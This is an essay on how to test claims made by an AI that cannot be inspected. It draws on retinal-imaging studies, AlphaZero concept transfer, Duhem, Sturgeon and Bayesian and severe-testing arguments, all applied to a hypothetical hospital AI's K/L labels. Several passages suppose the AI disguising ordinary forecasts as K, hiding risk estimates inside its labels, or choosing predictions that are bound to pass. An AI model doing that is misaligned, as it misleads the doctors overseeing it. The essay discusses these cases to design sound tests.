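### Reading a patient's sex from the eye

Researchers have already confirmed one difference that experts could not see. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients. They then tested the networks on 12,026 British volunteers and 999 patients of an American eye-screening service, none of whom had been in the training data. On both groups, the networks reached the area under the curve of 0.97 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The patients' records, like the man's list of coin tosses, supplied right answers that did not come from the networks.

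Could the networks have been using a trivial marker? The make of camera is an unlikely one, because the British study photographed its volunteers' eyes with a single model. A network might also recognise a person whose other photographs it had already seen. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, prevented this in their main test by never splitting one patient's photographs between training and testing. Their network reached 0.93 and identified 86.5% of the photographs correctly. On photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London its accuracy fell to 78.6%. (Both collections were anonymous and British, so the same patient could have been in both.)

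At Moorfields, the network's accuracy was 85.4% in eyes with a healthy fovea, the spot responsible for the sharpest vision, and 69.4% in eyes where disease had affected it. We would expect this gap if the network relied partly on the anatomy of that region, but not if it relied on a mark left by the camera. In one test photograph, the patient's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex, and the network predicted the genetic sex. A single photograph is only weak evidence that the network was using features of the body.

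Other results were more modest. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.80 from photographs of a mixed group of patients and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans. In their study of diabetic eyes, Delavari and colleagues matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, so that these factors would be of little use to the network. It still did clearly better than chance.

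Eye doctors can now be taught to do this to some extent. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, by Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment in which 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. The ophthalmologists improved greatly after the team taught them features it had found with the help of a network (standardised effect size 2.63, where 0.8 already counts as large). The team's conference abstract, *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, reports that five of nine suspected differences held up on new photographs. For example, men's eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker region around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

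This is better evidence than another high score from a network, because people can now identify and measure part of the difference. The rest is still unexplained, and the attention maps in the study by Poplin and colleagues may be a poor guide to it, because they came from smaller, weaker networks than the ones that scored 0.97.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Yamashita and colleagues compare this remaining mystery to chess and Go programs, which find excellent moves for reasons that are often unclear to people. In the AlphaZero study, researchers tried to teach grandmasters some of those reasons. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of the study, gives the detailed results.

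Each of the four grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts taken from AlphaZero's internal representations. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Three grandmasters improved from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7, and from 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the first puzzles and 47% of the new ones.

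In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then withdrew it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king, which made it worth giving up the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson, and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear exactly what their examples of the concept have in common, so people can apparently begin to learn a distinction before anyone can define it.

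The evidence for this is only suggestive. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a stated standard error of 0.12. If the 13 concepts count as separate observations, however, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be hard to attribute to luck, but the players may have learned to look for strange moves, or the later puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, and argue that players at this level already look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would have helped to test both explanations.

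A weaker version of AlphaZero learned to solve new puzzles for a concept faster when it trained on examples of that concept than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But the concept examples also improved its play in random positions more, so some of what it learned was probably general chess skill.

Other work suggests that strong chess programs use more than human ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a network of grandmaster strength. They detected these with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. This is weaker evidence than the teaching experiment, because failing to find a human concept in a network doesn't establish that the network contains a non-human one.

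The hospital could borrow the teaching method by showing anaesthetists some recordings labelled K and L and asking them to sort new ones. If they succeeded, they might eventually work out what they had learned to notice. They might also discover that it was only the make of the monitor. But there is a complication that chess mostly avoids. A solution in the AlphaZero study counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's own move, and people have good reason to trust that standard because AlphaZero wins games. Anaesthetists who learned to sort recordings as the AI does would have shown only that they agree with the AI. (Whether its labels predict anything further is a separate question.)

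### A real difference may not matter

The eye networks passed better tests than K is ever likely to face, but Korot and colleagues emphasise that their task "has no inherent clinical utility". A clinic does not need a photograph to find out a patient's sex. The difference might still matter for treatment. Delavari and colleagues suggest that diabetes may damage men's and women's eyes differently, but they present this as a hypothesis for further research. Researchers would have to test it by studying how the disease develops, not just by telling the photographs apart more accurately.

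Passing such a test also doesn't show that the difference matters morally. Suppose the colour-blind man's friend adds that it is wrong to own a red ball, and then answers correctly twenty times in a row. She would have done equally well if it were wrong to own a green ball, or if there were nothing wrong with owning either. If the AI passes a careful test on K and L, a doctor can no longer dismiss its warning by saying the labels are noise. But another doctor who suspects that L is the kind to avoid can cite the same result.

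## Getting a checkable prediction out of a moral claim

A doctor who trusts the AI and a doctor who suspects that L is worse can agree about every label. To settle their dispute by observation, they need an event that one of them expects and the other does not. But on its own, the sentence "K ought to be avoided" implies nothing about what a nurse will hear or a monitor will record. Most scientific theories also imply nothing observable on their own.

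### Duhem's point about theories

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a physicist can only test hypotheses in groups, never one at a time. Yasenchuk (1995), in *A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism*, illustrates this with Newton's law of gravity. According to the law, two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $d$ attract each other with the force

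$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{d^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. A rocket that climbs away from the earth does not refute this, since its engine pushes it too. Almost any motion is compatible with the law if other forces may be acting. To predict the path of Venus, an astronomer has to add auxiliary assumptions: that Venus and the sun are subject to no forces except each other's gravity, and that both move through empty space. With Newton's laws of motion, it then follows that Venus will obey Kepler's laws, which describe how a planet travels around the sun in an ellipse.

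If Venus strays from that path, the astronomer knows that at least one premise is false, but not which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two cases in which astronomers blamed an auxiliary assumption. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, they kept Newton's theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

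Suppose K patients say they sleep well, and the AI replies that they are too embarrassed to mention their nightmares. That explanation could be right, like the prediction of Neptune, or wrong, like the prediction of Vulcan. The hospital would have to check it another way, such as by recording the patients' sleep.

### A utilitarian principle that implies a fact

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon argued in 1984 that people can test moral principles in the same indirect way. The example in Sturgeon's essay, which Yasenchuk sets out, starts from a utilitarian principle, one that judges actions by the pleasure and pain they cause:

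1. An action is wrong if, and only if, the agent had an alternative that would have led to more pleasure on balance, after subtracting pain. (moral)
2. Deliberately killing a human being is always wrong. (moral)
3. So whenever someone deliberately kills a human being, an alternative would have led to more pleasure on balance. (factual)

Neither premise alone implies the third line. The third line contains no moral word, and people can look for exceptions to it, although they would have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Suppose they find a case in which somebody secretly kills a lonely, miserable man, and his heirs are so delighted that no alternative would have produced as much pleasure. Then at least one of the moral premises is false. Most people would give up the first, but a determined utilitarian could give up the second, and the facts of the case do not show which premise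 to reject.

A success would be even harder to interpret, because the word "wrong" appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. If we replace it with "praiseworthy" in both, the same prediction follows from the absurd view that it is praiseworthy to cause less pleasure than one could, and that killing is always praiseworthy. People have excellent reasons to reject that view, but those reasons come from their other moral convictions and not from the test.

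### The smiling Absolute

Jobe (1990), in *Sturgeon's Defence of Moral Realism*, objected that this recipe would let people "test" nonsense. The example, which Yasenchuk quotes, concerns "the Absolute", a name some philosophers have given to ultimate reality:

1. Anyone who is happy on a Sunday has the Absolute smiling on them at the time.
2. Anyone the Absolute smiles on is happy the next day.
3. So anyone who is happy on a Sunday is happy on the Monday.

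If Jones is happy on Sunday and miserable on Monday, the first two lines cannot both be true. But Jobe argues that this gives us no new reason to accept either of them, and does not even show that they can be true or false.

A. J. Ayer had run into a similar problem decades earlier. In 1936 Ayer proposed that a statement is about the world if it helps to imply an observation when joined to other premises. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* explains, every statement passes this test. Take any statement $P$ and any observation $O$, add the premise "if $P$, then $O$", and $O$ follows. Ayer then required, roughly, that the added premises be checkable themselves. In 1949 the logician Alonzo Church found a way around that too. Let $S$ be any statement at all, let $O_1$, $O_2$ and $O_3$ be three unrelated observations, and add the premise

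$$(\neg O_1 \wedge O_2) \vee (O_3 \wedge \neg S).$$

In words, either $O_1$ fails and $O_2$ occurs, or $O_3$ occurs and $S$ is false. This premise counts as checkable because, together with $O_1$, it implies $O_3$. Together with $S$, the premise implies $O_2$, so $S$ also counts as checkable.

Church's trick is logically valid, but nobody could use it in an experiment. One way to learn that the premise is true is to observe that $O_1$ is false and $O_2$ is true, but then there is nothing left to predict. The other way is to learn that $S$ is false. This suggests that a rule about the form of the argument will never be enough, and that we should ask what reason anyone has to believe the added premises.

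Yasenchuk gives three replies to Jobe. First, scientists use the same recipe, so the objection counts against their tests as much as against Sturgeon's unless Jobe can say what else a real test needs. Second, only meaningful sentences can be premises in a valid argument, so if talk of a smiling Absolute is nonsense, Jobe's three lines are not an argument and cannot be a counterexample. Third, no test can establish that a sentence is capable of being true or false. Someone who looks for an apple on the table can find out whether "there is an apple on the table" is true only because they already understand the sentence. Some philosophers think that moral sentences express attitudes and are neither true nor false. On Yasenchuk's view, that is a question about meaning, which no experiment could answer.

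The point about the apple seems right. The reply about nonsense is less useful to the hospital. Doctors can recognise that the smiling Absolute is suspicious because they know roughly what smiling is. If they cannot understand the AI's account of K, they cannot tell by reading it whether it is a deep truth or grammatical nonsense. The comparison with science does not answer Jobe's question, since we still want to know what separates the prediction about Venus from the prediction about Monday.

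### Auxiliaries need support of their own

Yasenchuk answers that the auxiliary assumptions must have independent support, meaning that a person could have good reason to accept them before deciding whether to accept the theory. Astronomers can use telescopes to look for other bodies near Venus and spectrographs to check for matter between the planets, and neither method assumes that Newton's law is true. Nobody has comparable evidence for an assumption about when the Absolute smiles.

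A failed prediction counts against a theory only if people have reason to believe the auxiliary assumptions without first assuming that the theory is true or false. Suppose their only reason to believe an auxiliary assumption comes from an earlier test that assumed the theory was true. If they reject the theory because the prediction failed, they lose their reason to believe the auxiliary assumption, and so their reason to blame the theory for the failure. If the earlier test instead assumed the theory was false, they had already rejected the theory before testing the prediction.

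Some moral theories have trouble with this requirement. A strict hedonist thinks that an action can only be wrong because of its effects on pleasure and pain. To support "killing is always wrong" independently, the hedonist would have to name something else wrong with killing, such as that it uses a person as a mere means, but the hedonist denies that anything else can make an action wrong. Yasenchuk considers a way out, which is that some other wrong-making feature might always accompany a loss of pleasure, much as animals with kidneys also have hearts. The utilitarian principle allows this, but it is very implausible because the most effective way to increase pleasure is often to use somebody as a means. The philosopher David Brink's theory that right actions are those that do most for human welfare faces a similar problem. Its supporters would struggle to say why it is right to help an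 old woman across the road without mentioning her welfare.

People could also accept that killing is wrong because the judgment survives calm reflection, without deriving it from any theory. Yasenchuk replies that we lack a good account of why such judgments would be reliable, and that the method could then refute only theories with less support than the judgment. The second complaint does not seem very damaging, because most people are surer that murder is wrong than they are of any general theory. That is why Sturgeon's example strikes so many of them as a refutation of utilitarianism. The first complaint is more serious for K, because nobody has a considered judgment about a distinction they cannot draw.

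Brink has an example that does meet the requirement. Suppose good people keep their promises even at great personal cost, and suppose Zenobia is a good person. Then she will keep her costly promise to Zelda. Her neighbours can have plenty of evidence that Zenobia is good, from her kindness or her honesty about money, without having any view on promises. Yasenchuk still doubts that a kept promise would confirm the moral principle, because Zenobia's upbringing might explain it better. (This assumes that evidence has to work by way of explanation, which *Moral Explanation* (2021) disputes.)

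Viggiano (2007), in *Moral Explanations and Ethical Naturalism*, adds that a test should compare a principle with the world and not just with another belief. Suppose we see children set fire to a cat and want to know whether torturing animals is wrong. If we answer by appealing to the principle that torturing any sentient being is wrong, we have only compared one moral belief with a more general one. But if we already believe it is wrong to do things that make us less sensitive to human pain, psychologists could examine the children to see whether the torture had that effect. The answer to the moral question would then depend partly on what they found. The belief about sensitivity is a bridge premise. If the psychologists found no effect, that would be only weak evidence that the torture was acceptable, since it could be wrong for another reason.

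### Three derivations for K and L

The prediction that K patients will have more nightmares looks like a test of the AI's moral claim. Writing out the premises shows otherwise:

1. K and L operations really differ. (factual: the reality claim)
2. In K operations the brain stores traces of the experience, and these traces disturb sleep for months. (factual)
3. K and L patients were otherwise equally likely to have nightmares. (factual)
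4. Patients describe their sleep honestly, and the nurses record their answers in the same way for both groups. (factual)
5. So K patients will report more nightmares three months later.

The prediction does not depend on the importance claim. It would still follow if the AI withdrew its statement that K ought to be avoided, and if the nightmares fail to appear, K might still be wrong for some other reason. The same is true of predictions about other effects on the body or behaviour, such as stress hormones the next morning, a racing pulse on the next visit, or missed appointments. These effects are comparatively easy to measure, and some could occur even in the version of the example where no patient ever notices or regrets anything.

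To involve the importance claim, the doctors could derive a prediction about welfare, meaning how well the patients' lives go:

1. The hospital ought to avoid K for the patients' own sake. (moral: the importance claim)
2. If a hospital ought to avoid something for a patient's own sake, it makes that patient's life go worse. (moral)
3. When a patient's life goes worse in this way, within a year the patient becomes less satisfied, or less able to work or enjoy company. (factual)
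4. The two groups were otherwise alike. (factual)
5. So K patients will score lower on these measures a year later.

This time the importance claim is one of the premises, but the AI can very easily keep it if the groups score the same. It can give up the second line instead. Plenty of people think that a surgeon who mocks an unconscious patient wrongs the patient, even if the patient never finds out and is no worse off. Or the AI can give up the third line, which is false anyway if no patient ever notices anything. The doctors do have independent evidence for premises like the third, from patients who suffered surgical errors or severe pain, but they understand those harms and don't know whether K resembles them.

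Or the AI could predict what people will think later. Suppose some volunteers have the sedation both ways, with a mixture of drugs that leaves their memory intact:

1. The hospital ought to avoid K. (moral: the importance claim)
2. People who remember both kinds of sedation and reflect calmly tend to reach the correct view of them. (partly factual, partly moral)
3. These volunteers remember both kinds and have reflected calmly. (factual)
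4. So most of them will say that the hospital ought to avoid K.

The second premise is a claim about how people think, but it also presupposes that one view is correct. Sturgeon makes a related historical claim, summarised in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, that opposition to slavery in the United States would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad. For K, the volunteers must not know which sedation the AI condemned, because otherwise the AI could make its own prediction come true. Krügel and colleagues found that chatbot advice can move readers towards opposite answers to the same moral question. The drugs that preserve memory might also change the experience.

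In all three derivations, the doctors must be able to support the auxiliary premises without relying on what the AI says about K. They can do this for the nurses' records and for the comparison of the two groups, but they may not be able to do it for the premises that connect K itself to the effect.

### When nobody can follow the derivation

In the first derivation, a neurologist can at least investigate whether stored traces disturb sleep. If K is incomprehensible, the AI cannot offer a premise like this. It can only say that K operations have a feature people cannot grasp, and that this feature leads to nightmares. The doctors have no independent evidence for that premise. They are in the same position as someone who has just been told that the Absolute's smile makes people happy the next day.

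The AI may also have based its prediction on something other than K. It knows each patient's age, drug doses and history of anxiety, and it might use these to forecast nightmares very well, then present K as the explanation. Similarly, a man might read the weather forecast every morning and then announce that it will rain because the river spirit is angry. He will often be right about the rain, but that is no evidence for the spirit. His neighbours could catch him more easily than the hospital could catch the AI, because they know what a weather forecast is and where he might have read one.

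Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, treats auxiliary hypotheses as tools that have to be reliable rather than premises that have to be true. On this view, perhaps doctors could rely on the AI's obscure step from K to nightmares if similar steps had worked before, just as a nurse can rely on a thermometer without understanding how it works. But the hospital needs to know whether the labels themselves contribute anything, and a record of correct predictions would show only that the AI forecasts well. An AI that ignored K and worked from the patients' ages and drug doses could build up the same record.

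### Forecasting with and without the labels

It can find out by taking the job of forecasting away from the AI. A separate forecaster, such as an ordinary statistical program, makes the predictions twice, once with the labels and once without them:

1. The AI labels a large number of operations, and an outsider seals the labels before anyone knows how the patients fared.
2. The hospital trains two copies of the forecaster on earlier operations whose outcomes it knows. One copy gets the variables doctors understand, such as age, anxiety, drug doses and the hour of the operation. The other gets the same variables plus the AI's K/L labels.
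3. For each new patient, both copies state a probability of nightmares.
4. Nurses who have seen neither the labels nor the forecasts interview the patients.
5. The outsider compares the accuracy of the two copies.

A common way to measure accuracy is the Brier score. Let $f_i$ be the probability that the forecaster gave patient $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the patient had nightmares and 0 otherwise. Then for $n$ patients

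$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i)^2.$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower scores are better. The contribution of the labels is the difference

$$\Delta = B_{\text{without}} - B_{\text{with}}.$$

Consider two imaginary hospitals, each with 500 K and 500 L operations. In both of them 130 K patients have nightmares and 70 L patients do, so the AI's prediction comes true equally well in each. Most K operations take place at night and most L operations in the morning:

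| Patients with nightmares | K, night (400 patients) | K, morning (100) | L, night (100) | L, morning (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 120 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Second hospital | 104 | 26 | 14 | 56 |

In the first hospital, 30% of the night patients and 10% of the morning patients have nightmares, regardless of label. Suppose each copy of the forecaster has learned these percentages. The copy given only the hour and the copy also given the labels both score 0.150, so the labels contribute nothing, and the AI's successful prediction reflected only the timetable.

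In the second hospital, 26% of K patients and 14% of L patients have nightmares at either time of day. A forecaster that knows only the hour predicts 23.6% for night patients and 16.4% for morning patients, because the hour is a rough guide to the label. It scores 0.1587 without the labels and 0.1564 with them, so $\Delta$ is about 0.0023.

That improvement is only about 1.5%, but it shouldn't be dismissed, because most of the score comes from nobody being able to predict which patients, among those with a 26% risk, will have nightmares. To check whether the improvement is luck, the outsider can shuffle the labels among patients operated on at the same time of day, recalculate the score, and repeat this thousands of times. In the second hospital, fewer than one in a thousand shuffles would score as well as the real labels.

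This solves the problem of the river spirit, at least for variables the forecaster has. If the AI works out its predictions from age and drug doses, then adds K without having used it, the K labels won't help a program that already has that data. The doctors can find this out without following the AI's derivation.

### What the labels' success leaves open

The AI might still hide a forecast inside the labels. It could examine each recording, estimate the patient's risk of nightmares by a method doctors don't know, and write "K" whenever the risk is high. The labels would then improve the forecasts, but "K" would mean only "likely to have nightmares".

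The hospital can make this harder by choosing the outcome only after the outsider has sealed the labels. Somebody draws it at random from a long list that might include nightmares, blood pressure and missed appointments. A fresh copy of the AI, which has the AI's account of K but none of the recordings, must then predict which group will have more of it. Labels that only encoded a risk of nightmares would be little help with unrelated outcomes. But the labels could still pass if the AI had labelled the frail patients K, because frail patients do worse on many measures. So the forecaster should also have information on frailty and every other mundane explanation the doctors can think of, though they may miss some.

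The result also depends on how good the forecaster is. A crude program may miss that a certain combination of pulse and drug dose is dangerous. If the AI's labels happen to mark that combination, they will help the crude program, although a better one would not need them. A very powerful forecaster with the complete recordings may learn to distinguish K from L without the labels, in which case adding them will change nothing even though K is real. The doctors should therefore run the test with several forecasters and state which variables each one had. A success shows that the labels carry information about the outcome that a particular forecaster could not get from the variables it had.

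The difference between K and L could carry information about nightmares without causing them. For example, a weak heart might both change the recording and disturb the patient's sleep. The hospital could rule this out by again tossing a coin to decide which patients get the adjusted drug timing. If those patients then had fewer nightmares, the adjustment would be the cause, but it might work through something other than the difference between K and L, as Semmelweis's chlorine worked for a reason he did not suspect.

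None of these refinements helps show which label marks the morally worse cases, because swapping the labels before training would leave the forecaster's score the same. If the labels improve forecasts only of, say, a hormone level the next morning, the doctors still need a reason to think that one level is morally worse than another.

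## How much one confirmed prediction counts

Suppose the hospital runs its test and the prediction comes true. Nurses who have not seen the labels find more nightmares among the K patients. A doctor who doubted the AI should now doubt it less, and probability theory gives a rule for how much less. The doctor can apply it to the reality claim, that K and L operations differ in some way people cannot detect. (Whether the support carries over to the importance claim is a separate problem.)

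### Bayes's rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.10 is the same as odds of 0.10 to 0.90, or 1 to 9. If $R$ is the reality claim and $E$ is the result of the test, then

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(\neg R \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid \neg R)}.$$

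The new odds that a claim is true are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example in which one patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a positive result changes the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

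Now suppose 200 patients have had K and 200 have had L, and about a fifth of all patients have nightmares. The AI might make a vague prediction, that at least five more K patients than L patients will report them. If the labels were meaningless, this would still happen by luck about 30% of the time. Or it might make a sharp prediction, that at least 17 more K patients will report them, which luck would produce only about 2% of the time. To keep the comparison simple, let both predictions have a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true. (A true claim can still lead to a failed prediction, for instance if patients are too embarrassed to mention their nightmares.) A doctor who begins at 0.10 then reasons as follows:

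| Step | Vague prediction | Sharp prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Old odds | 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9 | 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 | 0.9 / 0.02 = 45 |
| New odds | 1/9 × 3 = 1/3 | 1/9 × 45 = 5 |
| New probability (odds divided by 1 + odds) | 1/3 ÷ 4/3 = 0.25 | 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83 |

If 100 of a thousand claims like the AI's are true and each claim comes with a vague prediction, 90 of the true claims would pass, along with 270 of the 900 false ones. Only a quarter of the claims that pass would then be true. With sharp predictions, the same 90 true claims would pass but only 18 false ones, so about 83% of the claims that pass would be true.

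The starting figure of 0.10 is hard to justify, because nobody has a record of a thousand similar claims. After the sharp prediction succeeds, a doctor who started at 0.01 should move to about 0.31, and one who started at 0.5 should move to about 0.98. The two still disagree about how likely K is, but they can agree that the result multiplied the odds by 45.

Even that is only right if luck is the only way a false claim could pass, and it isn't. Suppose there is one chance in ten that, if the claim is false, the labels follow something ordinary such as the hour of the operation, which gives the sharp prediction a probability of 0.9 anyway. Then

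$$P(E \mid \neg R) = 0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.108.$$

The likelihood ratio falls from 45 to about 8, and the doctor should end with a probability of 0.48 rather than 0.83. Nearly all of that loss comes from an explanation that has only a one-in-ten chance. A Londoner who wondered whether dirty water lay behind Farr's law might have given that explanation the same chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, so a prediction that only undermines luck does not weaken the more serious competitors.

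### Severe tests

Philosophers disagree about whether a likelihood ratio is enough to describe a test. Mayo (2026) argues in *Severe Testing* that a result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning that it fits the result and would very probably have fitted less well if it were false. If luck is the only other explanation for a correct prediction, the vague prediction would expose a false claim 70% of the time and the sharp one 98% of the time, so in this case both approaches rate the sharp prediction as the better test.

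As Mayo points out, the better supported of two hypotheses can still be very poorly tested. This can happen when the comparison leaves out some possibilities. If someone sees a single white swan, "all swans are black" is refuted, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "90% of swans are white" is infinite. But the observation does little to rule out 50% or 70%. A Bayesian can meet this objection by including all the serious alternatives, as in the calculation with the hour of the operation, but has to think of them first.

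Mayo also objects to how researchers arrive at their evidence. When a clinical trial finds no benefit, a researcher may search the data until they find some group of patients that improved. Mayo compares this to the Texas marksman, who fires at a wall, draws a circle around the bullet holes that happen to be close together, and takes them as proof of his aim.

In the hospital, someone could search through twenty unrelated outcomes for a difference as striking as the sharp prediction required. If the labels are meaningless, the probability of finding at least one is

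$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33.$$

If the hospital publishes only that one, readers will calculate a likelihood ratio of 45, which counts as "very strong" evidence on a scale that many Bayesians use. But the search would have produced an equally impressive result a third of the time even if the labels were meaningless.

A Bayesian can rightly reply that the readers misdescribed the evidence. The evidence is that a search of twenty outcomes found at least one difference. The probability of that result is 0.33 if the claim is false and at most 1 if it is true, so the likelihood ratio is at most about 3. The doctor's probability for the claim should then rise from 0.10 to no more than 0.25, as with the vague prediction. But this reply applies only to readers who know about the search.

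The two sides disagree more deeply about whether the decision to stop collecting data affects what the data show. Suppose the nurses keep interviewing patients until the difference looks impressive. Many Bayesians hold that the data mean the same as if the nurses had planned that number of interviews. Mayo objects that a researcher who can continue indefinitely is certain to reach a conventionally "significant" result eventually, even if there is no effect. The hospital can avoid this dispute by fixing the number of patients in advance.

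The hospital cannot replace Bayes's rule with severity, because it needs a probability that K is worse to decide whether L is worth the extra cost. Mayo intends severity to measure how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. A bizarre claim can pass a severe test and still be improbable.

### Predicting a fact or fitting a known one

If the AI had already seen which of last year's patients had nightmares when it decided which operations to call K, it would be no surprise if K patients had more of them. Most people feel that a correct prediction about next year's patients would be stronger evidence, but philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance.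 John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that scientists should not give them much weight.

Mill's side can point out that a theory has the same content, and fits the facts equally well, no matter when somebody thinks of it. The economist John Maynard Keynes suggested that prediction seems special because people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. In his view, this reason makes the theory more credible, not the order of events.

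Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, agrees that timing is irrelevant but thinks it matters whether a theory needed a fact in order to be constructed. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's theory explained it, but it still supported the theory because Einstein had not used it to build the theory. In contrast, a creationist who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC can account for fossils by adding that God put bone-like objects in the rocks. This version fits the fossils perfectly, but they are a reason to adopt it only for someone who is already a creationist.

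Worrall calls this conditional support, and it also occurs in respectable science. A physicist who believes that light is a wave can calculate the wavelength of a sodium lamp's light from the pattern of light and dark bands it produces. The pattern supports that wavelength, given that light is a wave, but it doesn't show that light is a wave. If the same wavelength then correctly predicts the result of a different experiment, that result supports the wave theory itself. Similarly, astronomers had assumed an eighth planet to make Newton's theory fit the orbit of Uranus, and finding Neptune supported the theory as a whole.

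If the AI used nightmares to draw the line between K and L, the nightmares are evidence only of roughly where a hidden difference lies, if there is one. They would be evidence that the difference exists only if the same labels also predicted something the AI did not use, such as the patients' blood pressure six months later.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a different reason to value prediction. All data contain random error, and a theory that fits the data too closely fits some of the error too. This overfitting makes the theory worse at predicting new data. They suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a defective method only when it does nothing to prevent overfitting. In their example, Penny builds a theory from the first part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. Penny's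 theory has no advantage if both arrive at the same one, or if we can examine both theories and weigh how closely each fits the data against how many adjustable parameters it has. But if we can't see the theories or how they were made, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

The doctors are in the last of these situations, since they cannot read the AI's theory of K or count its adjustable parts. Patrick Maher makes the same point with coins in a thought experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes. One man watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand and is right about the first 99. His chance of guessing those 99 correctly was about $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$, so he probably has some method, and we therefore trust him about the last toss. However, the philosopher Marc Lange noticed that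 if the tosses alternate between heads and tails, we trust both men about equally, because anyone can see the pattern.

Worrall could accept all this and still hold that time order has no importance of its own. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that Maher's account is a less well formulated version of his own. For K, though, timing has a practical use that it lacks for a readable theory. Doctors cannot inspect the AI's reasoning to check whether it relied on last year's nightmares, but they can be sure it did not rely on nightmares that had not yet happened when it made its prediction.

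Prediction also brings a risk, which Dellsén (2025) describes in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*. Someone who has announced a prediction has a motive to bend the data towards it, while someone who has not yet formed a theory does not. The bending need not be deliberate. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, "N-rays", which supposedly made electric sparks slightly brighter. More than forty French scientists said they had seen the effect too, but N-rays do not exist. Dellsén thinks fitting a theory to known data can have this advantage even if prediction has advantages too. The hospital can keep the benefit of prediction and remove most of the risk by assigning the interviews to people who don't know what the AI predicted for each patient.

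### When the AI chooses what to predict

The calculations so far took the prediction as given. If the AI chooses the prediction, it can choose one it already expects to come true for ordinary reasons. For example, it may have noticed that K patients are more anxious, which makes a difference in nightmares very likely whether or not K is real. Suppose the prediction has a 0.90 probability of coming true if the reality claim is true and 0.88 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.02, and a success raises the doctor's probability for the claim from 0.10 to 0.102. Twenty such successes, each independent of the others, would raise it only to about 0.15, although twenty correct predictions out of twenty would look impressive in a report.

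This can happen even if the AI is honest. If someone asks it for predictions it is confident about, it will naturally choose those that the ordinary facts already favour.

It is therefore better for people to choose the outcomes. They should look for cases where the AI's claim and the ordinary explanations lead to different expectations. Karl Popper wanted the same from a "crucial" test, as Rubin (2025) explains in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*. If the statistical forecaster from the previous section already gives an outcome a probability of 0.88 without using the labels, the doctors can drop that outcome and try another.

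People who don't understand K may also choose outcomes that are unrelated to it. A true claim about K might have nothing to do with patients' eyesight, in which case an eyesight test would again have a likelihood ratio of 1. So after the doctors list the outcomes, the AI should state how probable each one is if its claim is true. It can decline to predict some of them, but only before anyone knows the results.

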